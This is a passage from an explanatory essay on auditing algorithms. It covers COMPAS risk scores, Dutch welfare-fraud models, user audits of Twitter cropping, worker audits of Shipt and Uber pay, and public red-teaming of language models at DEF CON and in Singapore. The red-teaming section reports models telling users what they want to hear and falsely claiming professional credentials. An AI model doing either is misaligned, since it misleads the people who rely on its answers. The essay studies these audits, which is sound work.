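| Other people flagged | 200 of 500 | 160 of 600 |
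| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

The program identifies the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the people it flags are equally likely to reoffend in either group. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are one and a half times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

The developer could try to remove the gap by flagging more people in group B, until 240 of its 600 non-reoffenders were flagged. To keep the share of flagged people who reoffend unchanged, the program would also have to flag 360 of the group's 400 reoffenders. It would then miss 10% of reoffenders in group B but 40% in group A, so the groups would have unequal false negative rates instead of unequal false positive rates.

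In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If white defendants had reoffended at the same rate as Black defendants, and the other two terms in the formula had not changed, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 38% instead of 23%. In this calculation, different base rates therefore account for much, but not all, of the gap.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same reoffending rate in each group, reoffenders should have the same average score in each group, and so should non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same overall rate. The proof also applies to human decision-makers,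 so replacing COMPAS with a judge's intuition would not remove the trade-off.

The mathematics doesn't show that COMPAS is unbiased, because both sides measured reoffending by new arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are distorted, and a score can have equal predictive value for both groups while reproducing that distortion.

The dispute is hard for lay readers to follow because the two sides answered different questions. Northpointe reported how often people with a given score reoffend, which is what a judge wants to know. A defendant who intends to stay out of trouble would care more about ProPublica's figure, which measures how likely the program is to label people dangerous when they don't go on to reoffend. Both questions are easy to understand without the formula, but a reader who sees only one answer can't tell that the other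 exists, and a developer can choose to publish the more flattering figure. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Specialists can work out which combinations of fairness criteria are impossible, but they have no special authority to decide which kind of error a court should tolerate.

Because ProPublica published its data, other specialists could check the journalists' work. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in the datasets for two-year reoffending. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to reconstruct parts of the COMPAS formula and disputed some of ProPublica's claims about how it works. It also suggested that officials may often miscalculate COMPAS scores, and that secrecy makes such mistakes hard to notice. Northpointe had given ProPublica only the basics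 of the formula and withheld the calculations as proprietary.

The sheriff's office, which paid about $22,000 a year for the system, promised to study the findings closely. It also told ProPublica that the county did not use the scores in sentencing. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* later examined more than 10,000 of the county's court records from before and after COMPAS was introduced, and the results suggest that the scores did affect sentencing. Judges were much less likely to sentence people with low scores to confinement than they had been with comparable people before COMPAS. Some defendants therefore seem to have benefited from the program, and withdrawing it could have harmed them.

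### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, raised concerns about the city's welfare model before the journalists published their audit. Since 2017 the city had used the model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. On average it selected about 1,000 people a year for investigation. In 2021 the office's report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") warned that the model might produce biased results, for instance by using low literacy as a stand-in for another characteristic. Recipients could not see how the model had contributed to their selection. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations.

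Two members of parliament asked whether the government would have the project stopped. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021) records state secretary Knops's answer in June that municipalities were responsible for obeying the law. Knops also passed on the city's assurance that an internal audit had approved its precautions against bias, and that the model used no legally protected characteristics such as nationality. The journalists later obtained the list of 315 inputs, which included gender and marital status, both protected under Dutch equal-treatment law.

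Rotterdam stopped using the model later in 2021. A WIRED story republished by the Pulitzer Center attributes the decision to the outside auditors' findings.

By then the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports was trying to obtain models of this kind across Europe. It sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, according to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. The city held back the trained model, the file that calculates the scores, until it faced a possible court case.

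It never agreed to release the data it had trained the model on. Officials instead sent charts summarising the data, and the reporters found that the file behind the charts contained the individual records, without names or postcodes. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the team consulted privacy experts and media lawyers before deciding to use the data and delete it after publication. Getting all the material took nearly two years.

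Lighthouse and WIRED then ran two kinds of test. The first compared the groups as they were, for example by checking how many women and men scored above the high-risk threshold. But women and men might also differ in age or language skills, which could also affect their scores. For the second test, the team made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Any difference in the results had to come from the gender field.

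In the second test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score, and people with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely as people with good Dutch. Parents made up a much larger share of the high-risk group than of the full data, but changing only parenthood had little effect, so most of that difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. The effects also added up, and an invented profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high-risk score as a profile with the opposite characteristics. Age had the largest effect, although the city had trained the model on only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880.

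The model also performed poorly. In its own evaluation, the city judged it only 50% more accurate than picking people at random, and random checks had found irregularities in about 21% of cases. These figures suggest that roughly two thirds of the people the model selected had done nothing wrong.

Braun and colleagues did not have the outcomes of individual investigations, so they couldn't calculate false positive rates as ProPublica had. They also couldn't rule out that some groups scored higher because those groups broke the rules more often. The differences in scores were still informative, since a high score could bring investigators into someone's home, but Braun and colleagues couldn't use them to show whether the model was wrong more often about mothers than about other people.

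Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and confirmed that its own tests had produced similar ones. It had changed the variables four times before giving up on the model. It also admitted that its code included a script for checking whether certain groups were overrepresented, which it had never used.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam wanted to avoid such results. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to replace caseworkers in deciding which new welfare applications needed investigation. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, excluding gender, nationality and age, with a technique that lets people see how each one affects the score. When Lighthouse requested the documents in early 2023, the city complied immediately.

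Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists the applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
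| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests the reverse, the same kind of conflict between measures as in the COMPAS dispute. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

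From June to August 2023 the city used the adjusted model on real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations than before and was hardly any better at picking the right cases. In November the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot.

The journalists, now working with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, published their audit in June 2025. They confirmed most of the city's results and also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city had not checked. The adjustment for nationality had widened the gap between parents and other applicants.

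People on welfare had objected to Smart Check long before either analysis. Amsterdam's Participation Council has 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. City staff presented the plan to them in autumn 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story. The city responded to their criticism by using fewer variables and dropping age. But in March 2022 the members still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

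The city carried on, with approval from its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. The project manager, Paul de Koning, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to support the plan. But no bias test could have answered the members' objection that the whole project was disproportionate. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study of benefit recipients which suggests that the members' attitude is not unusual. Even a right of appeal raised the recipients' trust in such systems only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of them.

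Elected councillors had even less influence than the Participation Council. They learned of the pilot in March 2023, after years of development and in the month the city had planned to start it.

### What the audits needed

The material available to reporters limited what they could learn from each audit. ProPublica could calculate error rates but could not see how the score worked. In Rotterdam, reporters could see how the score worked but could not calculate error rates. In Amsterdam, they had the model and the outcomes but had to rely on the city to run the tests honestly and correctly.

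| | COMPAS | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Scores and jail records from the sheriff | More than 100 in a dozen countries | One to the city |
| The model itself | No | Yes | Yes, several versions |
| Real outcomes | Yes, from court records | No | Yes, as totals |
| The authority | Subject to a strong open-records law | Shared the code, but released the model only under legal pressure | Cooperated and ran the tests |
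| Time | Two years of follow-up records | Nearly two years to get the material | Eight months of testing |

Lighthouse had no sign that Amsterdam had altered any numbers, but the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, Lighthouse thinks this kind of remote access could become a model for auditing public systems without exposing personal data. It would work only with an authority that was willing or required to cooperate.

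All three audits needed people who could do statistics. Six people wrote the Rotterdam methodology, and ten outside specialists, including Chouldechova, reviewed the design. The total costs are unclear, but Lighthouse describes spending scarce funds on information requests in countries such as Ireland that increasingly charge for them. Lighthouse also had outside support from the Eyebeam Center for the Future of Journalism, which helped it publish an interactive version of the Rotterdam model. The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds journalism, lists the Amsterdam investigation among its reporting projects. A local newspaper would struggle to pay for two years of requests that might produce nothing.

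Many requests produce nothing. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers (2023) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit, tried to investigate Fraudcaster, a program that cities and states buy to detect benefit fraud. Many agencies never replied, which is illegal. Others sent contracts that mentioned tests of the program, then refused to release the results because they were proprietary or confidential. In Michigan, an unemployment system called MiDAS wrongly denied benefits to tens of thousands of people, and their lawyers learned most of what they know about the system through lawsuits. Ten years after MiDAS launched, one of the lawyers was still unsure whether they had ever seen the actual algorithm.

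Sometimes an agency has no audit to release. By 2025 Lighthouse had investigated welfare-fraud systems in five European countries. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse that it had never tested its model for bias. French campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminated against disabled people and low-income applicants, and a judge, unlike a newspaper, can order an authority to answer.

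### Did public disclosures help?

The public disclosure that helped ProPublica most was the Broward County court clerk's searchable online criminal records, which were unrelated to AI. Without them, the reporters could not have checked the scores against what people later did. Northpointe's own validation study was of limited use to them because it did not examine whether the score was more likely to mislabel one racial group than another.

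Amsterdam did not submit Smart Check to the Algorithm Register until spring 2023, by which time the Participation Council had been objecting to it for more than a year. Residents could have learned from the entry that the model existed, but the error rates by nationality came from tests the city ran for the journalists. In Rotterdam, the audit office's public report identified the right dangers, but measuring them required the model, which the city handed over reluctantly, and the training data, which it released by accident.

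A published document can still help reporters work out what to ask for. The Fraudcaster contracts showed which tests the supplier had to carry out, and a register entry that mentioned an impact assessment could likewise point reporters to a document to request. This only helps if somebody can force the authority to release the requested document.

Advertising archives come closer to giving reporters usable evidence directly. Facebook's Ad Library is a searchable public collection of the platform's advertisements, so a journalist can look up a campaign without asking permission. *Seeing What Others Are Seeing* (Leerssen, 2023) includes a study with Tom Dobber of how journalists use the library to hold online advertisers to account, based on an analysis of news coverage and interviews. Advertisements are also easier to interpret than model files, since a reporter can see at once that an ad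 makes a false claim.

Leerssen discusses three design problems with the archives: which advertisements the platform includes, how it deals with advertisers who hide their identity, and how it records whom they targeted. If the platform misses a political advertisement, a reporter who searches for it may wrongly conclude that it never ran. An archive also gives little insight into the platform's ranking system, because only the company holds all the data needed to understand it.

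### Who gained?

The journalists' findings do not appear to have shut these systems down, because both cities acted before the findings were published. Rotterdam suspended its model in 2021, although the MIT Technology Review story credits Lighthouse's 2023 investigation with forcing the suspension. Amsterdam ended its pilot 19 months before the journalists published their results. But Groot Wassink told councillors that a biased algorithm would have been hard to defend against critics, so the expectation of scrutiny may have influenced Amsterdam's decision.

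The journalists may have had more effect on Rotterdam's next model. When Lighthouse published its findings in March 2023, the city was developing a replacement and declined to share details. It had paused that work by June, as it confirmed to its council in September (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023). The Dutch data protection authority was also asking questions by then. The timing makes it plausible that the audit contributed to the pause, but the city was under pressure from others too.

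Rotterdam has also made it clearer who is responsible for its algorithms. In 2021 its audit office criticised the city because no one had final responsibility for them. Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) describes an arrangement in which one alderman is responsible for how the city governs algorithms and others are responsible for particular uses. The council can ask for rules and hold the executive to account. The council had already asked the audit office for a second investigation, which led to much milder criticism, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

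Researchers gained a great deal from ProPublica's COMPAS audit. Its data became a standard test for theories of fairness, and Lighthouse used the definitions of fairness that came out of that research when it designed its tests for Rotterdam. Public officials learned from the audits too. But benefit recipients in Amsterdam now face the same kind of human screening as before Smart Check. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on caseworkers' biases.

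None of the three audits appears to have brought compensation to people whom a system had wrongly flagged. The clearest individual success in ProPublica's story came from a lawyer, years before publication. Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, received two years in prison after a judge saw his COMPAS scores. His public defender appealed and called the creator of COMPAS, who testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months.

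In the journalists' audits, affected people mostly provided evidence and examples. Lighthouse and its partners interviewed more than a dozen people in Rotterdam who had been through fraud investigations, and used the interviews to choose which profiles to test. One of them, Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two, said repeated investigations had damaged her health although she had done nothing wrong. Such interviews can direct an audit towards harms that a statistician might overlook. But the journalists decided what to test and when to publish, whereas in audits begun by workers the people affected can set the question themselves. The Participation Council in Amsterdam had some of that influence, since it changed the model's design, but it had no power to stop the pilot.

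## Can users and workers audit AI systems themselves?

Some users and workers have tested AI systems themselves instead of leaving it to journalists and officials. They see a system's output every day without filing an information request, but each normally sees only their own results.

### How users investigate a system

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people noticed a harmful pattern while using a product and investigated it. The paper divides such an audit into four phases: someone notices a problem, they tell others, the group forms and tests hypotheses, and ideally the company fixes the problem. Many audits stop before the last phase.

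The best-known case began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call with a colleague. Twitter's software cropped large pictures by predicting which part people would look at first. The preview showed only the user, who had lighter skin than the colleague. When the user flipped the picture to swap their positions, the preview still left the colleague out.

Other users joined in. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. The tester then swapped their ties, in case the software preferred McConnell's red one to Obama's blue one, but the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. Lighthouse used the same logic when it changed only the gender field in Rotterdam's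 data. Twitter's users could do this without access to the model because the website immediately showed them the results.

Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) described how the company tested its cropping software before launch. Staff combined two faces from different groups in one image, recorded which face the software selected, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias, but Twitter admitted that it should have published the method.

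The company then ran a larger test. If the software had treated groups equally, it would have chosen each face half the time. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the results differed from parity by 4% in favour of white people over Black people, and by 8% in favour of women over men. By then Twitter had started showing photos of standard proportions in full on its phone apps, having concluded that people, not an algorithm, should decide how to crop their pictures.

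The users were therefore right about the direction of the racial bias, but it was much smaller than the most widely shared examples suggested. A few striking pairs of pictures can't measure how often software prefers one group, and people have less reason to share a test that shows no bias. Twitter's original test was too small to settle the question either. With 200 trials, chance alone typically moves the result by about 3.5 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035), so the test could easily have missed a bias of around 4 points.

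Users had also posted crops that focused on a woman's chest or legs. Twitter checked 100 images per group and found that the software missed the head in about three. In those, it focused on things like the number on a sports jersey. The public had to rely on the company for this check, though Twitter released its code so that others could repeat the analysis.

In January 2019, a user had complained that the same software cut off the heads of two women, but not of two men, in the preview of a news article. Few people joined the discussion or ran tests, and the complaint achieved almost nothing. Shen and colleagues cannot explain why the response was different in 2020, but suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more alert to racial bias that year.

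The user audits that get the most publicity don't necessarily have the best evidence either. From 2011, small-business owners suspected the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They shared their experiences on Yelp's own forum, and the dispute received wide publicity and led to many lawsuits, which failed for lack of scientific evidence. Guests on Booking.com found that a hotel with the lowest mark in every category still got an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. Their evidence was much firmer because they knew which marks they had entered, whereas the business owners had to guess why Yelp's filter had hidden a review. The guests had no forum and attracted little attention, but Booking.com later reduced the minimum score to 1.

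Users' main advantage over a company's testers is that they encounter situations the testers didn't think of. One team spent months reducing racial and gender bias in its image-captioning software. It learned only after launch that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". But these cases are weaker evidence about people with no technical background. Several of the 15 began with a researcher or programmer, and many of the Twitter users had some technical knowledge, though few knew much about algorithms.

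### What workers can learn by pooling their pay data

A worker whose pay falls can't easily tell whether the algorithm has changed or it was just a bad week. Comparing many workers' records can help. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes an audit of Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company owned by the retailer Target. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines Uber's pay in Britain, and *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) examines it in Colorado. The table shows who did what in each audit.

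| | Shipt | Uber in Britain | Uber in Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and their organisations | Collected pay records and helped design the tool | Requested their data, helped interpret it and helped choose what to measure | Suggested the topic, rejected a risky method and recruited drivers |
| Academics | Built a text-message chatbot and analysed the records | Cleaned and combined the files and calculated the results | Built a website, analysed the rides and wrote reports |
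| Data | 213 workers in the 2020 report, 140 in the 2022 paper | 258 drivers, 1.5 million trips | 45 drivers, 76,625 rides |

Shipt originally paid its workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it switched to an algorithm with an undisclosed formula. A spokesperson told Salon (2020) that the algorithm considered traffic, the time of day and the complexity of the order.

Because the old formula was public, anyone with a shopper's records could calculate what each order would have paid under it. Shoppers had begun saving screenshots and compiling spreadsheets. Coworker.org, which supports workers' campaigns, then brought in Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, whose chatbot transcribed and analysed the records. Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020) reported that 41% of the shoppers were earning less under the new system,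 losing an average of 11% per order. Average pay across all orders had risen slightly, so Shipt's claim that average pay had held steady or increased was accurate but concealed these losses.

Coworker.org argued that the losses weren't random errors, because the same people kept losing. But Shipt's explanation could also fit this pattern, since a shopper who mostly took expensive but easy orders would consistently lose under a formula that rewarded effort. The shoppers couldn't check this without seeing the formula. People who suspected a pay cut also had more reason to send in their records, so the share of the whole workforce who lost pay may have been lower than 41%. The shoppers called a three-day stoppage for October 2020 and demanded a return to transparent pay. Their figures supported the demand, but Shipt did not have to meet it.

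### How Uber divides the fare

Uber used to keep a fixed percentage of each British fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately. It also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports, so drivers could no longer see how much Uber kept.

The fares were still in the data that Uber had to hand over under Article 15 of the GDPR. Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers, to request this data for them. Each response contained 40 to 45 files but no trip identifiers, so Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford had to match payments to trips by when they occurred. Fifteen drivers attended a workshop on what to measure. They particularly valued a chart, which some called "the real line", that counted time spent waiting for a job as working time. Uber's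 definition leaves this time out.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's income per hour on trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The hourly pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but do not deduct drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change.

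Uber said its share was stable at about 25%, and the audit confirmed that the mean share was. But Uber now kept a larger share of expensive fares. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, compared with £12.50 under a flat 25% commission. Uber has since begun to show drivers its average share for each week, which doesn't tell them how the share varies from trip to trip.

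Drivers had also complained that they could no longer predict their earnings. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in the next. A model trained on 2021 trips explained 84% of the variation in 2022 pay. One trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average for every trip. A model trained on 2023 trips predicted pay well again in 2024, so drivers may be able to relearn which jobs are worth taking.

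The 258 volunteers are a tiny share of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and people with grievances may have been more likely to take part. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed during the period, so the audit cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. The changes in how Uber split the fare are better evidence, because they follow directly from the new pricing. Worker Info Exchange has used the results to campaign for better public data on ride-hailing, but Binns and colleagues do not report that Uber changed its pricing in response.

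### From drivers' data to a law in Colorado

The Colorado audit was meant to influence legislation from the start. In 2023 a union failed to get a transparency bill passed. Some of its organisers thought that legislators had trusted the platforms' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. The union and the researchers therefore built FairFare, a website where drivers could share their Uber records.

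Uber kept an average of 30% of the fare on the rides in the dataset. The researchers left out rides on which Uber lost money, which raises this average. Binns and colleagues included such rides, so the two results are not directly comparable.

The audit also corrected the drivers' beliefs. Those who answered a survey guessed that Uber kept 55% of their fares, when it kept 33%. They considered 21% fair. An organiser who had relied on drivers' impressions could have gone into negotiations with a figure that was far too high.

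Colorado's governor signed SB 24-75 in June 2024. Since February 2025, the law has required ride-hailing companies to show drivers, on a single screen after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Drivers can now work out Uber's share without an access request or a statistician's help.

FairFare's contribution to the law is harder to establish. Two union leaders told the researchers that the data had prepared them for negotiations and influenced the bill's wording. Calacci and colleagues cannot trace any particular phrase to the data, and they warn that the leaders may have been reluctant to criticise a project they wanted to continue. One of the researchers was also a part-time organiser for the union. The organisers found extreme cases especially useful as evidence, such as rides on which Uber had kept 80% or more. The law makes an unfair split easier for drivers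 to see, but it does not limit Uber's share or set a minimum wage, so they can't demand a different one.

### How companies make outside audits difficult

The simplest way for a driver to find out what a passenger paid is to ask. Uber bars British drivers from doing this, and the Colorado organisers reported that drivers there had lost their accounts over such conversations. The FairFare researchers originally planned to put a QR code in each car so that passengers could enter the price. Drivers pointed out that they could lose their income if a passenger complained or if Uber treated the code as forbidden advertising.

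The researchers switched to Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves workers' records after they log in. This protected drivers from passengers' complaints, but drivers had to trust another company with their data. Argyle did not provide Lyft's passenger prices, so the audit could cover only Uber. A court order could still reveal which drivers had taken part. Organisers found that many drivers were wary of signing up, even when asked repeatedly.

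A legal right to data removes some of these obstacles, but the company still controls what the files look like. In February 2022 Uber changed the meaning of one field in its responses, so the British researchers could not calculate Uber's share of fares for the following year. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers to get any data. Calacci and Pentland mention a 2021 legal battle that ended with an order for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to share data and reveal details of their automated decisions.

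Uber argued in that case that giving drivers complete location records could harm passengers' privacy. This concern is reasonable because a trip may end at somebody's home. It is a much weaker reason for withholding the fare, which reveals far less about the passenger.

Academics who collect data from platforms face similar barriers. Calacci and colleagues report that platforms have raised the price of access to their data and banned researchers' accounts. A ban may end a research project, but it is more serious for drivers because their livelihood depends on their accounts. Legal protection for worker audits would therefore need to cover the people who supply the data as well as the researchers.

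### Tools for lay auditors

Researchers have also built tools that guide people with no technical training through an audit. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes one of these, IndieLabel, which tests Perspective API, a system that publishers use to detect abusive comments. A user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model to predict how this person would rate a much larger set. It then shows where Perspective disagrees with the predictions, and the user can look through examples, write notes and produce a report for the developer. An audit takes about half an hour.

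Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, tried the tool with 17 people without technical training. Working separately, the participants found the same kinds of fault as earlier expert audits, and some the experts had missed. For example, Perspective wrongly flagged comments that discussed race or sexual assault, and slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. Participants also disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others wanted it banned altogether. More testing cannot settle such a disagreement, so a developer has to choose which rule to apply.

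Because experts had already audited Perspective, the researchers could judge what the lay auditors added. Neither account describes any response from Perspective's developers. The service will close at the end of 2026 because its operators want to work on "new challenges", according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Publishers will have to switch to other systems, and someone will have to check those for the same faults.

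*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach on Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, or prompts. Users compare the results of two prompts side by side, report anything harmful and discuss each other's reports. One participant saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the images for "Indian people", which were noticeably better in quality. Three quarters of the 164 reports involved such comparisons.

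Deng and colleagues conclude that participants discovered previously undetected harms. Their evidence is weaker than the evidence for IndieLabel, because they mostly describe harms that participants had overlooked at first, rather than comparing the reports with an expert audit of the same model. The 45 participants were students at an American university, and most of their reports were about race or gender. Hardly any reports combined less obvious characteristics, such as disability and education.

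Worked examples helped participants get started. Those who read more examples reported more problems for each prompt they tried, but they often submitted variations on what they had read. The researchers also paid 84 other people to check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers understood why a report's author considered an image harmful. For a few reports, most checkers did not understand why, although every member of the research team did. The researchers suspect that some of these reports came from people in minority groups that had few members among the checkers. Filtering reports by majority vote could therefore remove the kind of knowledge that makes lay auditors useful.

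Ten people who evaluate generative AI for companies read the reports and thought they could act on them. They were imagining how they might use the tool, not fixing their own products, and Deng and colleagues describe no changes to Stable Diffusion. Several of the evaluators thought that other users' surprise at a report was a good sign that it should take priority. One said the surprise showed how people would react if somebody posted the image on Twitter. This suggests that a company may rank findings partly by the bad publicity they could bring, which would disadvantage people whose problems attract less attention, like the women in the 2019 cropping complaint.

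More recent projects try to involve groups as well as individuals. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes audit tools that researchers designed with educators in Hawai'i, and notes that few earlier tools were built for a particular community. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a system that lets a community evaluate language models by what its members were trying to do and whether they felt they had succeeded.

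In other designs, the company makes the final decision. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workflow in which AI agents help users find and report faults and then combine the reports on a dashboard. The company's staff decide which reports deserve further attention. Companies have also organised events where users look for faults. Twitter held a contest in 2021 to find biases in its cropping algorithm, and AI developers have since turned to red-teaming events, in which participants try to make a model misbehave.

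## What does public red-teaming achieve?

Shipt's shoppers and Uber's drivers decided for themselves what to investigate. At a public red-teaming event, the organisers usually set the tasks and a time limit, and the companies agree to supply the models.

Red-teaming comes from the armed forces and computer security, where a red team plays the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan or a network. According to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), the organisers of most generative AI exercises bring a group together, give it access to a model and invite it to look for bad behaviour. They then analyse the results so that developers can reduce the faults and test later models for them.

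Participants normally type into a chat window and flag answers they consider false or harmful. Judges accept or reject each entry. The organisers keep the data and decide what to publish, so a participant who finds a serious fault may have no say in who learns about it.

### The 2023 DEF CON event

The best-known public red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers were AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

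*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes to work on 21 tasks and that winners received an Nvidia graphics card. The tasks drew on the principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, include a task about models that falsely claim to be licensed therapists or financial consultants.

The contestants held more than 17,000 conversations and submitted 2,702 entries. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that judges accepted 76% of the entries on faulty maths, 61% of those on geographic misinformation and 45% of those on legal misinformation. Contestants found it harder to make the models break their own rules.

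These figures don't show how often the models made mistakes, because contestants presumably submitted the conversations they thought had worked. They also describe models from 2023, so they don't indicate how well current AI handles maths or law.

A more lasting finding was that ordinary users who share their preferences and personal details in conversation may accidentally lead a model to tell them what they want to hear. This comes from the executive summary of the organisers' report, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). A developer that prepared only for hostile users could miss this problem.

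Most contestants had come for a hacker conference, so they were not very representative of the public, though SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, who made up about a tenth of the total.

### What local knowledge found in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital economy, used local knowledge more deliberately. In November 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, to test four language models for cultural bias (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, 2025).

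Participants helped decide what counted as a fault by voting before the event on which biases mattered most in their own countries. The discussion started from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard set of test questions about social biases in the English-speaking United States. Indian participants put caste first, which the benchmark doesn't cover. Vietnamese participants pointed out that prejudice in their country tends to favour older people over younger ones, the reverse of the usual Western concern.

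The organisers hid the models' names and told participants to write as ordinary users would, not as attackers. Participants earned more points for using fewer messages and bonus points for variety. They did the exercise once in English and once in a regional language. The table shows how many of the flagged answers the judges accepted as biased.

| Type of bias | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
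| Gender | 103 of 218 (47%) | 245 of 352 (70%) |
| Geography or national identity | 88 of 180 (49%) | 214 of 330 (65%) |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 115 of 207 (56%) | 190 of 298 (64%) |
| Wealth and social class | 67 of 145 (46%) | 186 of 281 (66%) |
| Biases specific to one country | 35 of 79 (44%) | 92 of 119 (77%) |
| All | 408 of 829 (49%) | 927 of 1,380 (67%) |

IMDA takes the results as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English. The widest gap is in the country-specific category, where American tests would be least likely to help. But IMDA's own staff scored the English entries, while an annotator from each country scored those in its language, so some of the gap may come from differences in how strictly they judged. Participants may also have been better at finding bias in the language they knew best.

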